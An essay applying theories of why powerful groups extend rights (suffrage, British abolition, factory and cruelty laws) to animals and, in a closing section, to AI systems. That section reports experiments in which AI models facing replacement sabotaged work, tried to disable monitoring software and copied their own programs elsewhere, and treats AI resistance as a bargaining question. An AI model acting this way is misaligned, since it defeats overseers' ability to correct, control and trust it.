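Electoral calculation probably determined when most legislatures gave women the vote, and sometimes which women got it. It does not adequately explain the Swiss vote of 1971, or why men in different parties and countries came to support a reform their grandfathers had thought absurd. Family interests may explain part of that change. But men had wives and daughters throughout the centuries in which they refused women the vote, so the explanation must also include something that changed, such as the value of schooling or men's opinion of what women could do.

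Acemoglu and Robinson are therefore partly right about values, but wrong if they mean that reform simply followed once men changed their minds. Teele warns against imagining that women won by waiting for men to see the justice of their claim. Swiss women had asked for the vote since 1868, and it took pressure from the civil defence campaign, the protests of 1968–69 and an international treaty to bring about two referendums of male voters. Women usually got the vote much sooner where parliaments could grant it without a referendum; German women got it 53 years before Swiss women. Persuasion seems to have worked best when it only had to win over some of the men in power and party competition led others to support reform.

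The belief that women should vote has also become self-reinforcing. Teele notes that since 1950 every new constitution that let men vote has included women on the same terms, and she attributes this partly to an international consensus. If a government denied women the vote in a new constitution today, hardly any women at home could punish it at the polls, though women in other countries can vote. Most governments do not even consider doing this, which is some evidence that the belief now influences governments even without the threat of losing votes.

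Where the decision stayed with local men, though, some never agreed. In the canton of Graubünden, 13 municipalities still refused women a vote in local affairs after 1972, when women could already vote in cantonal and national ones. The canton forced 11 of them to let women vote after a vote in 1983, according to the Institut für Kulturforschung Graubünden's *Frauenstimm- und Wahlrecht*. In Appenzell Innerrhoden, the last canton to hold out, women gained the vote only through a ruling by Switzerland's highest court.

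## Has altruism ever been enough? Slavery, children and cruelty to animals

People who won the vote could use it, so politicians always had some reason besides kindness to treat them well. Laws that protect a voteless group without giving it power are a better test of altruism. In the early nineteenth century, Parliament passed such laws for enslaved people in the colonies, children in textile mills, and cattle.

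Legal protection is weaker than a vote, however, because other people write the law, decide how strictly to enforce it, and can repeal it. Mill children and carthorses couldn't take a new complaint to the next election, as voters can, and had to wait for someone else to notice the problem. So even if altruism produced these laws, that is only weak evidence that it would lead anyone to share power.

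### What abolition cost Britain

In 1807 Parliament banned the British slave trade, and in 1833 it passed a law to free more than 800,000 people enslaved in the colonies. Britain also spent decades using treaties, threats and naval patrols to try to stop other countries' slave trades. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) calls this campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. It estimates that about 5,000 Britons died, mostly from disease, and that the campaign cost 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

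| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |

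These figures add up to 1.95 per cent, not 1.78. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which Kaufmann and Pape may already have counted as part of the slave trade.

The historian Alan Lester objects to how people use the total. Campaigners for a memorial to the navy's West Africa Squadron have said the patrols cost 2 per cent, when they cost at most 0.05 per cent. Most of the total is money Britain might have made by continuing to trade and exploit slaves. Giving up that income was a real sacrifice for some people, but its size is hard to estimate because ships and capital that left the slave trade could earn something elsewhere.

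The three costs the government bore directly come to 0.22 per cent a year. By Kaufmann and Pape's figures, between 1975 and 1996 rich countries gave almost the same share, 0.23 per cent, in foreign aid that recipients did not have to spend on the donor's goods. By this measure, abolition was generous but not unique.

Some supporters of abolition expected it to cost them money. In 1789, a group of 769 cutlers from Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade, although they thought they would lose exports to Africa if it were abolished. From 1835 to 1846, import duties that protected sugar grown in Britain's colonies, where slavery was ending, cost consumers at least £5 million a year.

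### Was slavery already unprofitable?

If slavery was already failing, Britain gave up little by ending it. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies were in decline and that abolition served British capitalism. Drescher (1977) replied in *Econocide* that Britain abolished the slave trade at the height of its potential because the public had mobilised against it.

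His evidence came from the trade statistics Williams had relied on. According to a summary in The New York Review of Books, the West Indian colonies' trade with Britain grew sharply between the early 1780s and 1800. Their share of British overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century and began to decline well after Parliament had cut off their supply of enslaved labour. British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805 and, according to Kaufmann and Pape, 15 per cent by 1850.

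Drescher's case is strong for 1807 but weaker for 1833. By then falling sugar prices had ruined many once-wealthy planters, as Hurst's *Remembering Abolition* notes. Abolishing the slave trade had helped to weaken them, which made it easier to abolish slavery. Planters who could no longer import slaves also had a selfish reason to want the navy to stop their foreign competitors from doing so, though Kaufmann and Pape think the planters had little political influence by the late 1830s.

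### Why Parliament acted

Many people in Britain thought slavery was wrong long before they did anything about it. By the 1770s hardly anyone defended it on principle, yet there was no significant campaign against it until the 1780s. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown describes this gap between holding a value and feeling compelled to act on it.

Kaufmann and Pape argue that religion supplied the motivation that altruism alone did not. The core of the antislavery movement came from Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. Many believed that God punished nations for their sins, and some took the loss of the American colonies as a warning. They also saw the planters as part of the same corrupt establishment that denied Dissenters equal rights at home. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the Dissenters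 made large sacrifices mainly to save and reform England, rather than out of concern for all humanity.

This makes the case look less altruistic, but perhaps not by much, since nobody would expect God to punish England for slavery without first thinking it wrong. More importantly, it suggests that many people may not make sacrifices for distant strangers unless their sympathy is joined to a cause closer to home.

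Conviction was still not enough to pass a law. About thirty MPs, nicknamed the "Saints", consistently opposed the slave trade on religious grounds. They won through what Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two groups support each other's bills. The Saints agreed on little except slavery, so they could not promise their votes on anything else. Instead, they could offer a government the chance to be associated with a popular cause.

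In 1791–92 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade. The Commons voted for abolition in 1792, but the Lords blocked it. Then revolution and war in France made conservatives suspicious of all reform, and abolition failed for more than a decade. Acemoglu and Robinson think fear of revolution won poorer men the vote, but here it delayed a reform.

By 1806 that fear had faded. Napoleon had restored slavery in the French colonies, so British politicians could present abolition as patriotic, and a new coalition government was determined to pass it. For conservatives who wanted to seem responsive to the public, abolition was also a safer concession than reforming Parliament, because most of its effects would occur overseas.

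The 1832 Reform Act gave the movement votes as well as signatures by enfranchising many middle-class Dissenters, who by one estimate made up 21 per cent of the new electorate. Between 1835 and 1857 the two main parties were 4 to 16 percentage points apart at general elections. Even at the widest gap, the losing party would have drawn level if 8 per cent of all voters had switched to it, equivalent to fewer than two in five Dissenters. Like the farmers' organisations that demanded votes for women, Dissenters could help people without votes by threatening to switch parties.

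In 1841 the Whig government tried to cut the duties on foreign sugar, much of which slaves had grown. Abolitionists objected, 33 Whig MPs abandoned the government, and it fell. But in 1846 Parliament equalised the duties on foreign and colonial sugar. Britain was still paying for patrols against the slave trade, but cheaper access to the British market increased the demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba. By the late 1840s West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 people a year.

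An attempt to end the patrols in 1850 failed. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied votes on withdrawing the patrols and found that MPs supported the patrols mainly because of ideology. This is some of the best evidence that conviction mattered, although MPs with strong views against slavery may also have had voters who shared those views.

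The patrols achieved less than their supporters hoped. They captured about 1,600 ships carrying some 150,000 people, but Lester stresses that many of these people had to serve as apprentices or soldiers instead of simply going free. He also cites the historian David Eltis, who thinks the patrols did little to end the trade until Brazil and Cuba withdrew from it. Kaufmann and Pape give Britain more credit, partly because Brazil acted in 1850 after British warships entered its harbours and burned slave ships.

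### Revolts, compensation and a reformed Parliament

Enslaved people could fight for their freedom even though they could not vote. In 1791 those in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose against their owners, and in 1804 they founded the independent state of Haiti. The revolt had a mixed effect on British opinion. Defenders of the slave trade blamed abolitionist ideas for it, and British planters profited from the collapse of their main competitor. But the revolt also showed how dangerous a slave colony could become.

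Another large revolt began in Jamaica at the end of 1831. Planters' militias killed hundreds of Black people, burned Methodist and Baptist chapels and tried to court-martial two missionaries. These reprisals disgusted much of the British public and gave Dissenters a grievance of their own. In 1832 Thomas Fowell Buxton, the abolitionists' leader in the Commons, warned MPs that the colonies would face civil war if slavery continued.

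Parliament banned the slave trade a little over three years after Haitian independence, and passed the law ending slavery within two years of the Jamaican revolt. The timing alone proves little, since British campaigns were growing in both periods. But the law of 1833 cannot have been purely altruistic, because the people it freed had just shown how hard it would be to keep them enslaved. The campaign against foreign slave trades is a better test of altruism. Captives on a Portuguese ship could neither threaten Britain nor reward it, yet Britain still tried to rescue them. However, the direct cost of doing so was the smallest figure in Kaufmann and Pape's estimate.

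The Parliament that ended slavery was also newly elected. In the mid-1820s, between 35 and 56 MPs were firmly committed to the planters, but by 1833 the number had fallen to between 12 and 19. Abolitionists had asked candidates to pledge support for emancipation, and between 140 and 200 of those who did won seats in 1832. In 1833 the movement sent Parliament 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters.

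Even this Parliament paid the owners £20 million in compensation, which Naked Capitalism's *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (2023) puts at about 40 per cent of the government's budget and 5 per cent of national output. More than 25,000 slaveholders received a share, and the total came to about £25 for each person freed. The freed people got nothing and had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" for several years.

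Most abolitionists opposed compensation because they denied that anyone could own a person. Marginal Revolution defends it as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery. That claim is hard to prove, but compensation certainly gave owners less reason to resist. It also avoided the commitment problem, because owners did not have to trust a promise of payments far into the future. And it moved much of the cost from a small group with a lot to lose to millions of taxpayers, many of them without a vote, who would each lose a little.

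The campaign continued after the owners received their compensation. Abolitionists complained that Britain had paid for freedom and not received it. In March 1838 a motion for the immediate end of apprenticeship won 215 of 484 votes, although the leaders of both parties opposed it. After another round of petitions, the government ended apprenticeship that August.

### Children in the mills

In 1830 Richard Oastler, a land agent, published a letter titled "Yorkshire Slavery". He accused local mill owners of condemning slavery in the colonies while working children to exhaustion at home. Oastler and his main allies in Parliament, Michael Sadler and Lord Ashley, were Tories and devout members of the Church of England, and none of them owned a mill.

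Adult mill workers had their own reasons to support the campaign for a ten-hour day for everyone under 18. Mills could not run without young workers, so the limit would have shortened the adults' day too. The Factory Act of 1833, passed in the same week as the law ending slavery, banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited those under 13 to 48 hours a week. But owners could use children in shifts and keep adults working as long as before.

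Mill owners lost some cheap labour under the Act, and poor families lost some wages. Four inspectors had to enforce it across the country. It exempted silk mills from some of its rules and did not apply to mines, farms, most workshops or the boys who climbed chimneys. In 1842 Parliament banned boys under ten from working underground, and in the 1860s it extended factory rules to most other industries.

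Children are also an unusual group to protect, because every voter has been a child, many voters have children, and children become workers, soldiers or criminals. Many reformers argued that neglected children would grow up to cause trouble, so taxpayers could support protecting them out of self-interest.

In the United States, laws against cruelty to children came soon after campaigners first organised to demand them in the 1870s. Serious federal limits on child labour came only in the 1930s. Children were equally powerless in both cases, but employers had much more to lose from limits on child labour.

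### The Cruel Treatment of Cattle Act

An anti-cruelty bill failed in 1809, and several others followed. In 1822 Richard Martin, an Irish MP nicknamed "Humanity Dick", finally persuaded Parliament to ban cruelty to cattle, a term that covered horses, donkeys and sheep as well as cows. *Stories from the origins of the animal welfare movement*, an informal history, describes how a donkey brought into court as evidence in one early case gained the law wide publicity.

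Two years later a clergyman and several MPs, including the abolitionist William Wilberforce, helped set up the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. It soon ran out of money, and its main employee went to prison for its debts. The patronage of the future Queen Victoria helped rescue it. So people who campaigned against slavery also helped animals, but for years their work for animals attracted far less public support.

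The country gave up very little under the Act. It let magistrates fine people who beat or abused an animal, but it did not stop anyone from working, selling or slaughtering one. Carters and cattle drovers, who had no vote, were the most likely to face prosecution. The Act did not protect dogs, cats or wild animals, or restrict the hunting that many MPs enjoyed. Parliament banned dog fights, cockfights and bull-baiting in 1835.

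Not all of its supporters acted for the animals' sake either. Many thought that cruelty corrupted the person who committed it, or wanted to spare the public a disgusting sight. These motives can protect a horse beaten in the street, but not an animal that suffers where nobody sees it.

### Allies or influence?

*What Helped the Voiceless?* (2020), a report by a student researcher, examines what such cases imply for groups that cannot speak for themselves, particularly future generations. It focuses on the abolition of slavery and the extension of the vote to poorer people, but also covers environmental protection and the control of genetic engineering.

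The report builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. In its model, one group decides whether to include another mostly by weighing its own material gains and losses.

| Makes exclusion more likely | Makes inclusion more likely |
|---|---|
| Profit from exploiting the group | The group's ability to resist |
| Costs of including it, such as higher taxes | The group's value as a political, military or economic ally |
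| Hostile values, for instance during a war | Sympathetic values |
| | Pressure from other societies |

Serfdom in eastern Europe ended mainly because rulers thought it made them militarily weak. Frontier states in America wanted settlers. In such cases the excluded people had something to offer or could pose a threat. A group with no influence lacks the first two advantages in the right-hand column, but every reason to exclude it remains. The report therefore warns against assuming that moral progress will continue until it includes everyone. It also argues that many policies that helped future generations, such as early rules on genetic engineering, were meant to protect people already alive.

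The model does not measure how much each factor matters, and its author used the same cases to build and support it. It is most useful as a list of factors to look for.

A researcher at the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how societies come to care about more kinds of beings, objected in the comments to the choice of cases. Working men campaigned for their own votes, and scientists who regulated genetic engineering were protecting themselves and their contemporaries. The researcher argued that movements led by allies, such as the campaign against slavery, are a better test of whether people will help those who cannot help themselves. The researcher also thought it nearly circular to include policies that helped future generations by accident and then find that concern for future generations had little to do with them.

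The author mostly agreed. The report was arguing against the simpler belief that past progress of every kind shows that progress will continue, and people whose optimism rests on the record of allies need not change their minds much. But the author also took the shortage of such movements as evidence. If winning the vote usually took a threat, then sympathy among voters was often too weak to produce a movement, at least when a lot of money was at stake.

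Kaufmann and Pape chose British abolition because it was the most expensive moral effort they could find. A list of famous ally-led successes also leaves out the causes that never attracted enough allies to become famous, which is easy to overlook.

### What made the gains last

| British law | Who paid most | Who campaigned | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade ban, 1807 | Merchants and planters | Petitioners and about thirty committed MPs | A sympathetic government and less fear of revolution |
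| End of slavery, 1833 | Taxpayers and the freed people who worked as apprentices | Dissenters, many of them new voters | The Reform Act of 1832 and the revolt in Jamaica |
| Factory Act, 1833 | Mill owners and poor families | Tory evangelicals and adult workers | A compromise that spared adult working hours |
| Cattle Act, 1822 | Carters and drovers | A few MPs | A cost too small to provoke much opposition |

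There was no case in which most of the people in power agreed to bear a large burden for someone who could do nothing for them. The law either required little of anyone, placed the main burden on others, or spread it thinly. Allies mattered most when they were organised and politicians needed their support, and they often had to wait years for an opportunity.

The British laws lasted, and Parliament strengthened most of them. Compensation left the planters with less to fight for, while the abolitionists stayed organised. Without these conditions, abolition could be reversed. France abolished slavery throughout its colonies in 1794, largely to keep control of Saint-Domingue, but Napoleon restored it in 1802. In Saint-Domingue, the formerly enslaved had an army and, helped by yellow fever, drove the French out. In Guadeloupe, French troops defeated those who resisted, and slavery returned until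 1848.

British emancipation survived without that kind of force, but it gave freed people little say in how their colonies were run. Most freed men in Jamaica could not meet the property qualification for voting, and the island did not adopt universal suffrage until 1944.

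## What the explanations imply for animals

No country has given animals the vote, so the four explanations can only suggest what would lead a country to do so. Under three of them, people in power have no reason to give animals the vote.

### No revolt and no votes

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich concede something only if a revolution is possible in at least some years. Animals can never revolt, so the model predicts that they will get neither the vote nor a temporary payment. Elephants do raid crops, and crowded farms spread viruses, but harm works as a threat only if it will stop once the other side concedes. Elephants cannot offer to leave the fields alone in return for a new law, and farmers can simply keep them out, for instance with bee colonies, a method Donaldson mentions in *Where politics fails*.

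The party-competition explanation does not apply to animals because an animal cannot reward a party at the next election. A human could cast votes on its behalf, but the parties would then compete for the human's support. The public-goods mechanism depends on there being more independent votes than a party can afford to buy, but a few officials who voted for millions of animals would be as cheap to win over as a landlord who controlled his tenants' votes.

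Sue Donaldson and the philosopher Will Kymlicka object to the idea that animals have no politics. In *Political Animals*, they describe a troop of olive baboons whose dominant males died of tuberculosis. The survivors, led by adult females, became more tolerant and cooperative, and young males who joined later learned to behave the same way. The new habits outlasted all the survivors. This is good evidence that baboons can change how they live together, but that ability gives them no influence over a government, because no politician's job depends on what baboons decide.

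Whether people include animals therefore depends on what people want, either for the animals' sake or for their own.

### How much altruism would it take?

Gladstone thought that a man had a moral claim to the vote unless he was unfit or dangerous. Animals fail this test because they cannot follow a debate or compare candidates, so their advocates need another argument. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals should be citizens because they already live in human societies, under human government, and because people bred them to depend on human care. The blog post *Citizenship* (2014) quotes their summary. Donaldson and Kymlicka add that animals' labour helped to build these societies, which resembles the Chartists' argument that men who performed the duties of citizens should also have the rights.

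Other philosophers start from the political scientist Robert Dahl's principle that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. But a voter can believe that animal suffering matters a great deal without accepting this principle. A reply to Donaldson and Kymlicka in GLOBALCIT's *Political Animals* discusses whether treating animals as moral equals requires treating them as political equals. Moral persuasion would have to achieve more for animals than it did for working men, whose ability to vote could at least be debated.

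An invented example makes it clearer what it means to say that inclusion "rests on altruism". Suppose a proposed law would benefit animals by 40 and cost each voter a certain amount. Each voter gives animals' interests some weight compared with their own. A weight of 0.05, for example, means that a benefit of 20 to animals matters as much to the voter as 1 for themselves. A voter supports the law if

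weight × benefit to animals > cost to the voter.

Suppose also that voters' weights are spread evenly from 0 to 0.1.

| Cost to each voter | Weight needed to support the law | Voters in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 0.025 | 75% |
| 1.5 | More than 0.0375 | 62.5% |
| 2 | More than 0.05 | 50% |
| 3 | More than 0.075 | 25% |

A law that costs 3 loses with 25 per cent of the vote. Campaigners could raise its support to 62.5 per cent either by persuading every voter to care twice as much about animals or by halving the cost, which would not require changing anyone's values.

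Animal testing seems to follow this pattern. According to *Representing Animals* (2024), 45 countries have wholly or partly banned cosmetics tests on animals. Yet research uses an estimated 58 million to 115 million animals worldwide, and industrial farming remains widespread. People can do without a new lipstick more easily than a new drug or cheap meat. In 2025 the Dutch parliament voted to phase out subsidies for monkey experiments over five years and spend the money on alternatives, which makes the change less costly for researchers.

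The example leaves out people who would lose much more than the average. The most caring voter has a weight of 0.1 and so values the benefit to animals at 4. If a pig farmer would lose 30, no weight in this range would win that farmer's support. Compensation might, as it did for slave owners in 1833, but it would increase the cost to everyone else.

It also shows why protecting animals is easier than giving them power. Suppose two possible laws would each benefit animals by 40, and one would cost voters 1.5 and the other 3. A majority would pass the first law and reject the second. Now suppose voters must decide whether to create a representative for animals who could get both laws passed. Together the laws would cost voters 4.5 and benefit animals by 80, so only voters who give animals' interests a weight above about 0.056 would agree, and they are just under 44 per cent of the total. A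 country can therefore have a majority for some animal welfare laws and a majority against giving animals a representative with real power.

Siobhan O'Sullivan, a political scientist, suggests a less demanding kind of persuasion in a symposium that includes Milburn's *Sentientist politics gone wild* (2020). Campaigners could ask why the law treats some animals so much better than others, instead of asking people to treat animals like humans. Dogs are now among the animals the law protects most heavily, but when an MP proposed protecting donkeys in the early nineteenth century, the Commons laughed, and laughed again when someone joked that dogs would be next. A voter who already cares about dogs may find it hard to explain why pigs deserve less. But people in O'Sullivan's part of the world eat pigs, so they would have to give up far more to protect pigs equally.

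### When people gain too

People sometimes have selfish reasons to help animals. If a law costs each voter 3 but prevents illness worth 1.5 to them, its net cost is 1.5, which is low enough for it to pass. If it prevents illness worth more than 3, even voters who care nothing for animals will support it.

The Dutch ban on new goat barns is an example. *Activiteitenverslag 2025*, the annual report of the Dutch Party for the Animals (Partij voor de Dieren), lists it among the year's successes. The party wanted to prevent suffering among goats, but people who live near goat farms also have a much higher risk of pneumonia. Industrial farms can also spread disease more widely, because crowding, stress and poor ventilation help viruses pass between animals.

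Such policies do only what the human interest behind them requires. The Dutch ban prevents farmers from building, expanding or moving goat barns, but does not remove goats from existing ones. If engineers invented a filter that protected the neighbours, much of the human case for the ban would disappear, and the goats would be no better off. People worried about disease can also kill infected animals instead of giving healthy ones more space.

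Conservation has a similar limit. People may want a species to survive because they enjoy seeing it or it pollinates their crops, without caring what happens to any particular animal. Donaldson complains that conservationists have spent enormous sums on species close to extinction and left little for animals that are still common. She says wild animal populations have fallen by an average of 60 per cent since 1970, so human interest in nature has not been enough to protect even their numbers.

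She goes further and argues that political decisions help animals only as a side effect of representing people. This is too sweeping, since in 2025 the Dutch parliament also backed a ban on painful training equipment for horses, which does nothing for public health. But she is right that these decisions leave animals without power. People who want to prevent pneumonia can vote for a ban without first giving goats a representative.

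### Parties that compete for people who care

A small group of voters that is willing to switch parties, such as the farmers' organisations that demanded votes for women, can have more influence than its size suggests. Advocates for animals might therefore win concessions without persuading a majority.

In 2006, the Dutch Party for the Animals became the first party of its kind to enter a national parliament. Its leader, Marianne Thieme, said that for other parties animal welfare was "a side dish on their political menu". She hoped that a competitor in parliament would remind them of it every day. To test whether this worked, Otjes (2012), in *Imitating the newcomer*, measured the share of speaking time the other parties spent on agriculture and how they voted on it between 2003 and 2010.

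Attention was low and flat before the 2006 election and rose sharply afterwards. The rise had already begun when an outbreak of Q fever, an animal disease, and debates about two policy proposals increased attention further in 2007 and 2008. Farming's economic importance cannot explain the change, because farming was becoming a smaller part of the economy. The agriculture ministry hired extra civil servants to answer questions from the Party for the Animals, and when the party tried to propose sixty motions in one budget debate, another MP said he was going home. In *The Hobbyhorse of the Party for the Animals* (2016), Otjes concludes that the party very likely caused the increase by starting a conflict over how parliament should talk about agriculture.

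The party had less effect on how its competitors voted. Their order from right to left on agriculture was almost the same after it arrived, although Labour and the liberal party D66 swapped places. The share of votes on which the established parties all agreed fell from 19 to 3 per cent, which suggests that the party exposed disagreements more than it resolved them. But Otjes's method compares the parties with one another, so it could miss a change if they all became slightly friendlier to animals at once.

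In *Is Animal Rights more than the Hobby Horse*, Otjes later proposed to separate two ways the party might influence other parties. It might persuade them by describing the issue differently, or it might use parliamentary rules to make them discuss it. The earlier results fit the use of parliamentary rules better, because the other parties talked more about the subject without changing their positions.

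Nearly twenty years later the party remains small. It entered parliament with 1.83 per cent of the vote, and in October 2025 it won 2.08 per cent and three of the 150 seats (*2025 Dutch general election*). It did better at some elections in between. Dutch seats are closely proportional to votes, so a party needs less than 1 per cent to win one. Under a system where a party must come first in a constituency to win a seat, 2 per cent spread across the country would usually win nothing. *Party Politics for Animal Advocacy*, a review, finds that animal parties typically get up to 3 per cent of the vote. Small victories, such as bans on particular kinds of hunting, seem to be common, but bans on widespread farming practices are rare.

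Ranked voting gives such parties another source of influence. Suppose two large parties have 49 and 48 per cent of first choices and an animal party has 3 per cent. The animal party's supporters can decide who wins through their second choices. Australia's Animal Justice Party has used this influence by offering to recommend large parties' candidates to its supporters in return for concessions, according to Faunalytics' *Using Minor Political Parties To Advocate For Animals*.

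A large party will not make a promise that wins 2 per cent of the vote among animal lovers but loses 3 per cent among farmers and people worried about food prices. This may be why the Dutch party's successes in 2025 were mostly limited measures. For example, parliament backed its proposal to lower the maximum temperature for transporting animals from 35 to 30 degrees. The party also introduced a bill to end factory farming, which would cost far more. In the European Parliament that year, it failed to stop a majority from voting to ban names such as "veggie burger" for plant-based food.

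Helping animals may also become a cause associated with one political side. Stichting DierRecht's *Dieronvriendelijk stemgedrag tijdens Schoof I* (2025) examined votes on 80 animal-friendly motions from December 2023 to October 2025. It ranks the Socialist Party and the alliance of GreenLeft and Labour, all on the left, among the most supportive parties, alongside the Party for the Animals. If other parties come to see help for animals as help for the left, they will have a reason to undo it when they win. But not all animal lovers are typical left-wing voters. *Two shades of Green?* (Otjes and Krouwel, 2015) found that the Party for the Animals' voters were less cosmopolitan than GreenLeft's and trusted politics less. A party outside the left might therefore be able to win some of them.

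Party competition can thus turn the concern of a few people into laws that most voters would not have demanded. This process still depends on altruism, but 2 or 3 per cent of voters may be enough to get such laws passed if they care more about animals than about which large party governs.

### Humans who speak for animals

Donaldson and Kymlicka want political institutions to include animals directly. In *Zoopolis*, they propose citizenship for domesticated animals and self-government for wild animals on their own territory. Animals such as urban foxes and raccoons, which live among people without belonging to a shared society, would have a right to stay but fewer claims on human help. People using orcas' waters would have to respect the orcas' right to govern themselves, and city councils would have to consider animal residents when planning.

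They have since put more emphasis on doing politics with animals, rather than having humans decide what is good for them. At some sanctuaries for formerly farmed animals, people watch how the animals use the space and respond by enlarging a pond or adding shelters. This helps people learn what animals want, but it works because the people there have already chosen to listen. A cow cannot dismiss a manager who sees that she wants a larger pond and refuses to build one.

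Alasdair Cochrane, a political theorist, proposes more conventional representatives in *Sentientist Politics* (2018). He argues in the symposium with Milburn that ordinary legislators would neglect animals because they also represent humans, and because animals cannot hold them to account. He wants some representatives to work only for animals, including wild ones. They would spend time with the animals and act as trustees, using their own judgement about the animals' interests. Humans would choose these representatives in regular elections. To reduce the influence of voters' self-interest, Cochrane suggests citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people question the candidates and study the evidence.

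Others have proposed reserving seats for an animal rights party, changing the electoral system to give such a party more influence, or appointing an independent ombudsman (The Irish Times' *Some people believe animals should have political representation. But which animals?* (2024)). None of these proposals would give each animal a vote. O'Sullivan cites an estimate that people slaughter 150 billion animals a year, nearly twenty times the number of people alive. Gladstone thought a class could be too numerous to give the vote to safely, and few voters would accept being outnumbered on that scale.

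*Representing Animals* argues against all forms of proxy voting. If animals' interests are simple, such as not being tortured, nobody should put them to a vote, just as nobody should vote on whether a human may live. If their interests are complicated, a human representative cannot know them well enough. Either way, politicians could use animals' votes for their own purposes.

The warning about politicians is sound, but the rest of the argument leaves out much of ordinary politics. Everyone can know that a hen wants room to move without knowing how large a cage should be or how quickly farmers should have to replace old cages. Cochrane also points out that animals' interests conflict with those of people and other animals, so someone has to decide between them. A representative who only partly understands hens could still do better than a committee where nobody is responsible for considering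 them.

### Who would defend the proxies?

Proxy representation is much less secure than a vote. Suppose 100 voters admit 100 new ones, and later only 25 of the original voters still approve. If the new voters all vote to keep their rights, an attempt to take the vote back loses by 125 to 75. Now suppose the 100 voters create a representative for animals instead, and support again falls to 25. The voters can then abolish the post by 75 to 25, because the animals cannot vote to keep it.

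Support could fall this far without anyone caring less about animals. In the altruism example, support drops from 62.5 to 25 per cent if the cost to each voter rises from 1.5 to 3, perhaps because food becomes more expensive.

Promises to animals raise a similar commitment problem, but poor people who doubted a promise could revolt and animals cannot, so humans lose nothing by making a weak one. The only people with a reason to make the promise binding are those who already care about animals and worry that later voters will not.

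The proxies can also abandon their cause. The Belgian party DierAnimal won a seat in the Brussels regional parliament, but its representative left the party in 2020 after a conflict and kept the seat, according to the Animal Politics Foundation. In 2025 Niko Koffeman, one of the Dutch party's senators, gave up his membership and publicly distanced himself from the party, leaving it with one senator from November. At the next election, only human supporters can punish a politician who has changed sides, and they may misjudge who has betrayed the animals.

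Existing institutions give proxies for animals little power. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 created a committee to consider how government policy affects animals' welfare, but the committee can only advise, and Parliament can abolish it with an ordinary law. In 2025 the Dutch city of Gouda decided to appoint someone to speak for nature, including animals, when it consults residents on matters that affect them. This ensures that someone raises the subject, but that person has no veto.

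One reply is to entrench animals' rights in a constitution, as Cochrane proposes in *Sentientist Democracy*. If adopting and repealing a right both required a two-thirds majority, voters in the altruism example would keep a right until its cost reached about 2.67, rather than 2 under a simple majority. But they would adopt it only if its cost was 1.33 or less. Entrenchment therefore makes a right last longer, but the rights that pass are likely to be ones with a low cost to voters. Cochrane himself notes that existing constitutional clauses on animal welfare have proved compatible with industrial farming.

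Courts can make such rights stronger than voters intended, and can rule against a majority, as Switzerland's highest court did when it gave women the vote in Appenzell Innerrhoden. Women there could campaign and explain what exclusion meant to them, but an animal needs a human to bring the case and a judge willing to read a vague clause strictly. Politicians can also amend the law or appoint different judges, although both may take years.

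Permanent organisations are probably the better safeguard against quiet neglect. Charities can monitor farms, bring cases and warn the public when a government tries to weaken the law. They can also last for two centuries, as the RSPCA has since Richard Martin's allies founded it in 1824. They still need donors, but a few committed people can pay for work that most voters would never do themselves. Donaldson says that charities have achieved little because no ministry or other public body has the power and the duty to act on their demands. A permanent public body could have both, if later governments kept it and funded it properly.

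Citizens' assemblies may help to find measures that most people will accept. Comment Central's *Why I'm telling government it's time to walk the walk* is a participant's account of a British assembly on animal welfare whose members included an abattoir worker. The assembly's recommendations included a body to regulate pet ownership and codes on meat packaging that shoppers could scan for information. These measures are more modest than an end to factory farming, but a government would find them easier to adopt and its successors would have less reason to repeal them. *[Short Version] What Helped the Voiceless?* similarly advises people who gain power to seek changes that enough others will accept, so that the changes last after those people lose power.

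It also suggests how more ambitious reforms could last. If a law closes an industry, its former owners and workers eventually move on, and fewer people have a reason to campaign for its return. The law could then survive even though animals cannot vote, and even if their allies lose power. The Dutch ban on new goat barns lacks this advantage because it leaves existing farms in business, and some of their owners will want to expand.

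## What the explanations imply for AI systems

Nobody knows whether any AI system has interests, meaning that its life can go well or badly for it. If none does, refusing AI systems the vote wrongs nobody, so the case for treating them justly depends on their having interests. Predictions about threats and votes apply either way, because a government may have to bargain with anything that pursues goals and can do harm, whether or not it feels anything.

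Unlike animals, AI systems can follow a debate, state a demand and, if a country let them vote, fill in a ballot. So the explanations that ruled out animals may not rule out AI systems.

### Damage without a demand

Damage by an AI system, like a crop raid by elephants, is a threat only if it comes with a demand and would stop once the demand was met. The AI company Anthropic assessed four incidents in September 2026 in which its Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, so the damage came with no demand.

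Some experiments come closer to resistance. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes tests in which researchers told AI models that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models made deliberate mistakes, tried to disable the software monitoring them, or copied what they took to be their own program to another server. But hidden resistance cannot win a concession, because nobody knows what to concede. To bargain, a system would have to reveal itself, and its owner could then delete or retrain it.

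Owners' control over AI systems makes repression very easy, which in Boix's theory is a reason not to share power. Owners may even be able to remove a system's wish to resist by retraining it, which no government could do to mill workers. As long as owners keep this control, the threat explanation predicts that AI systems will get nothing.

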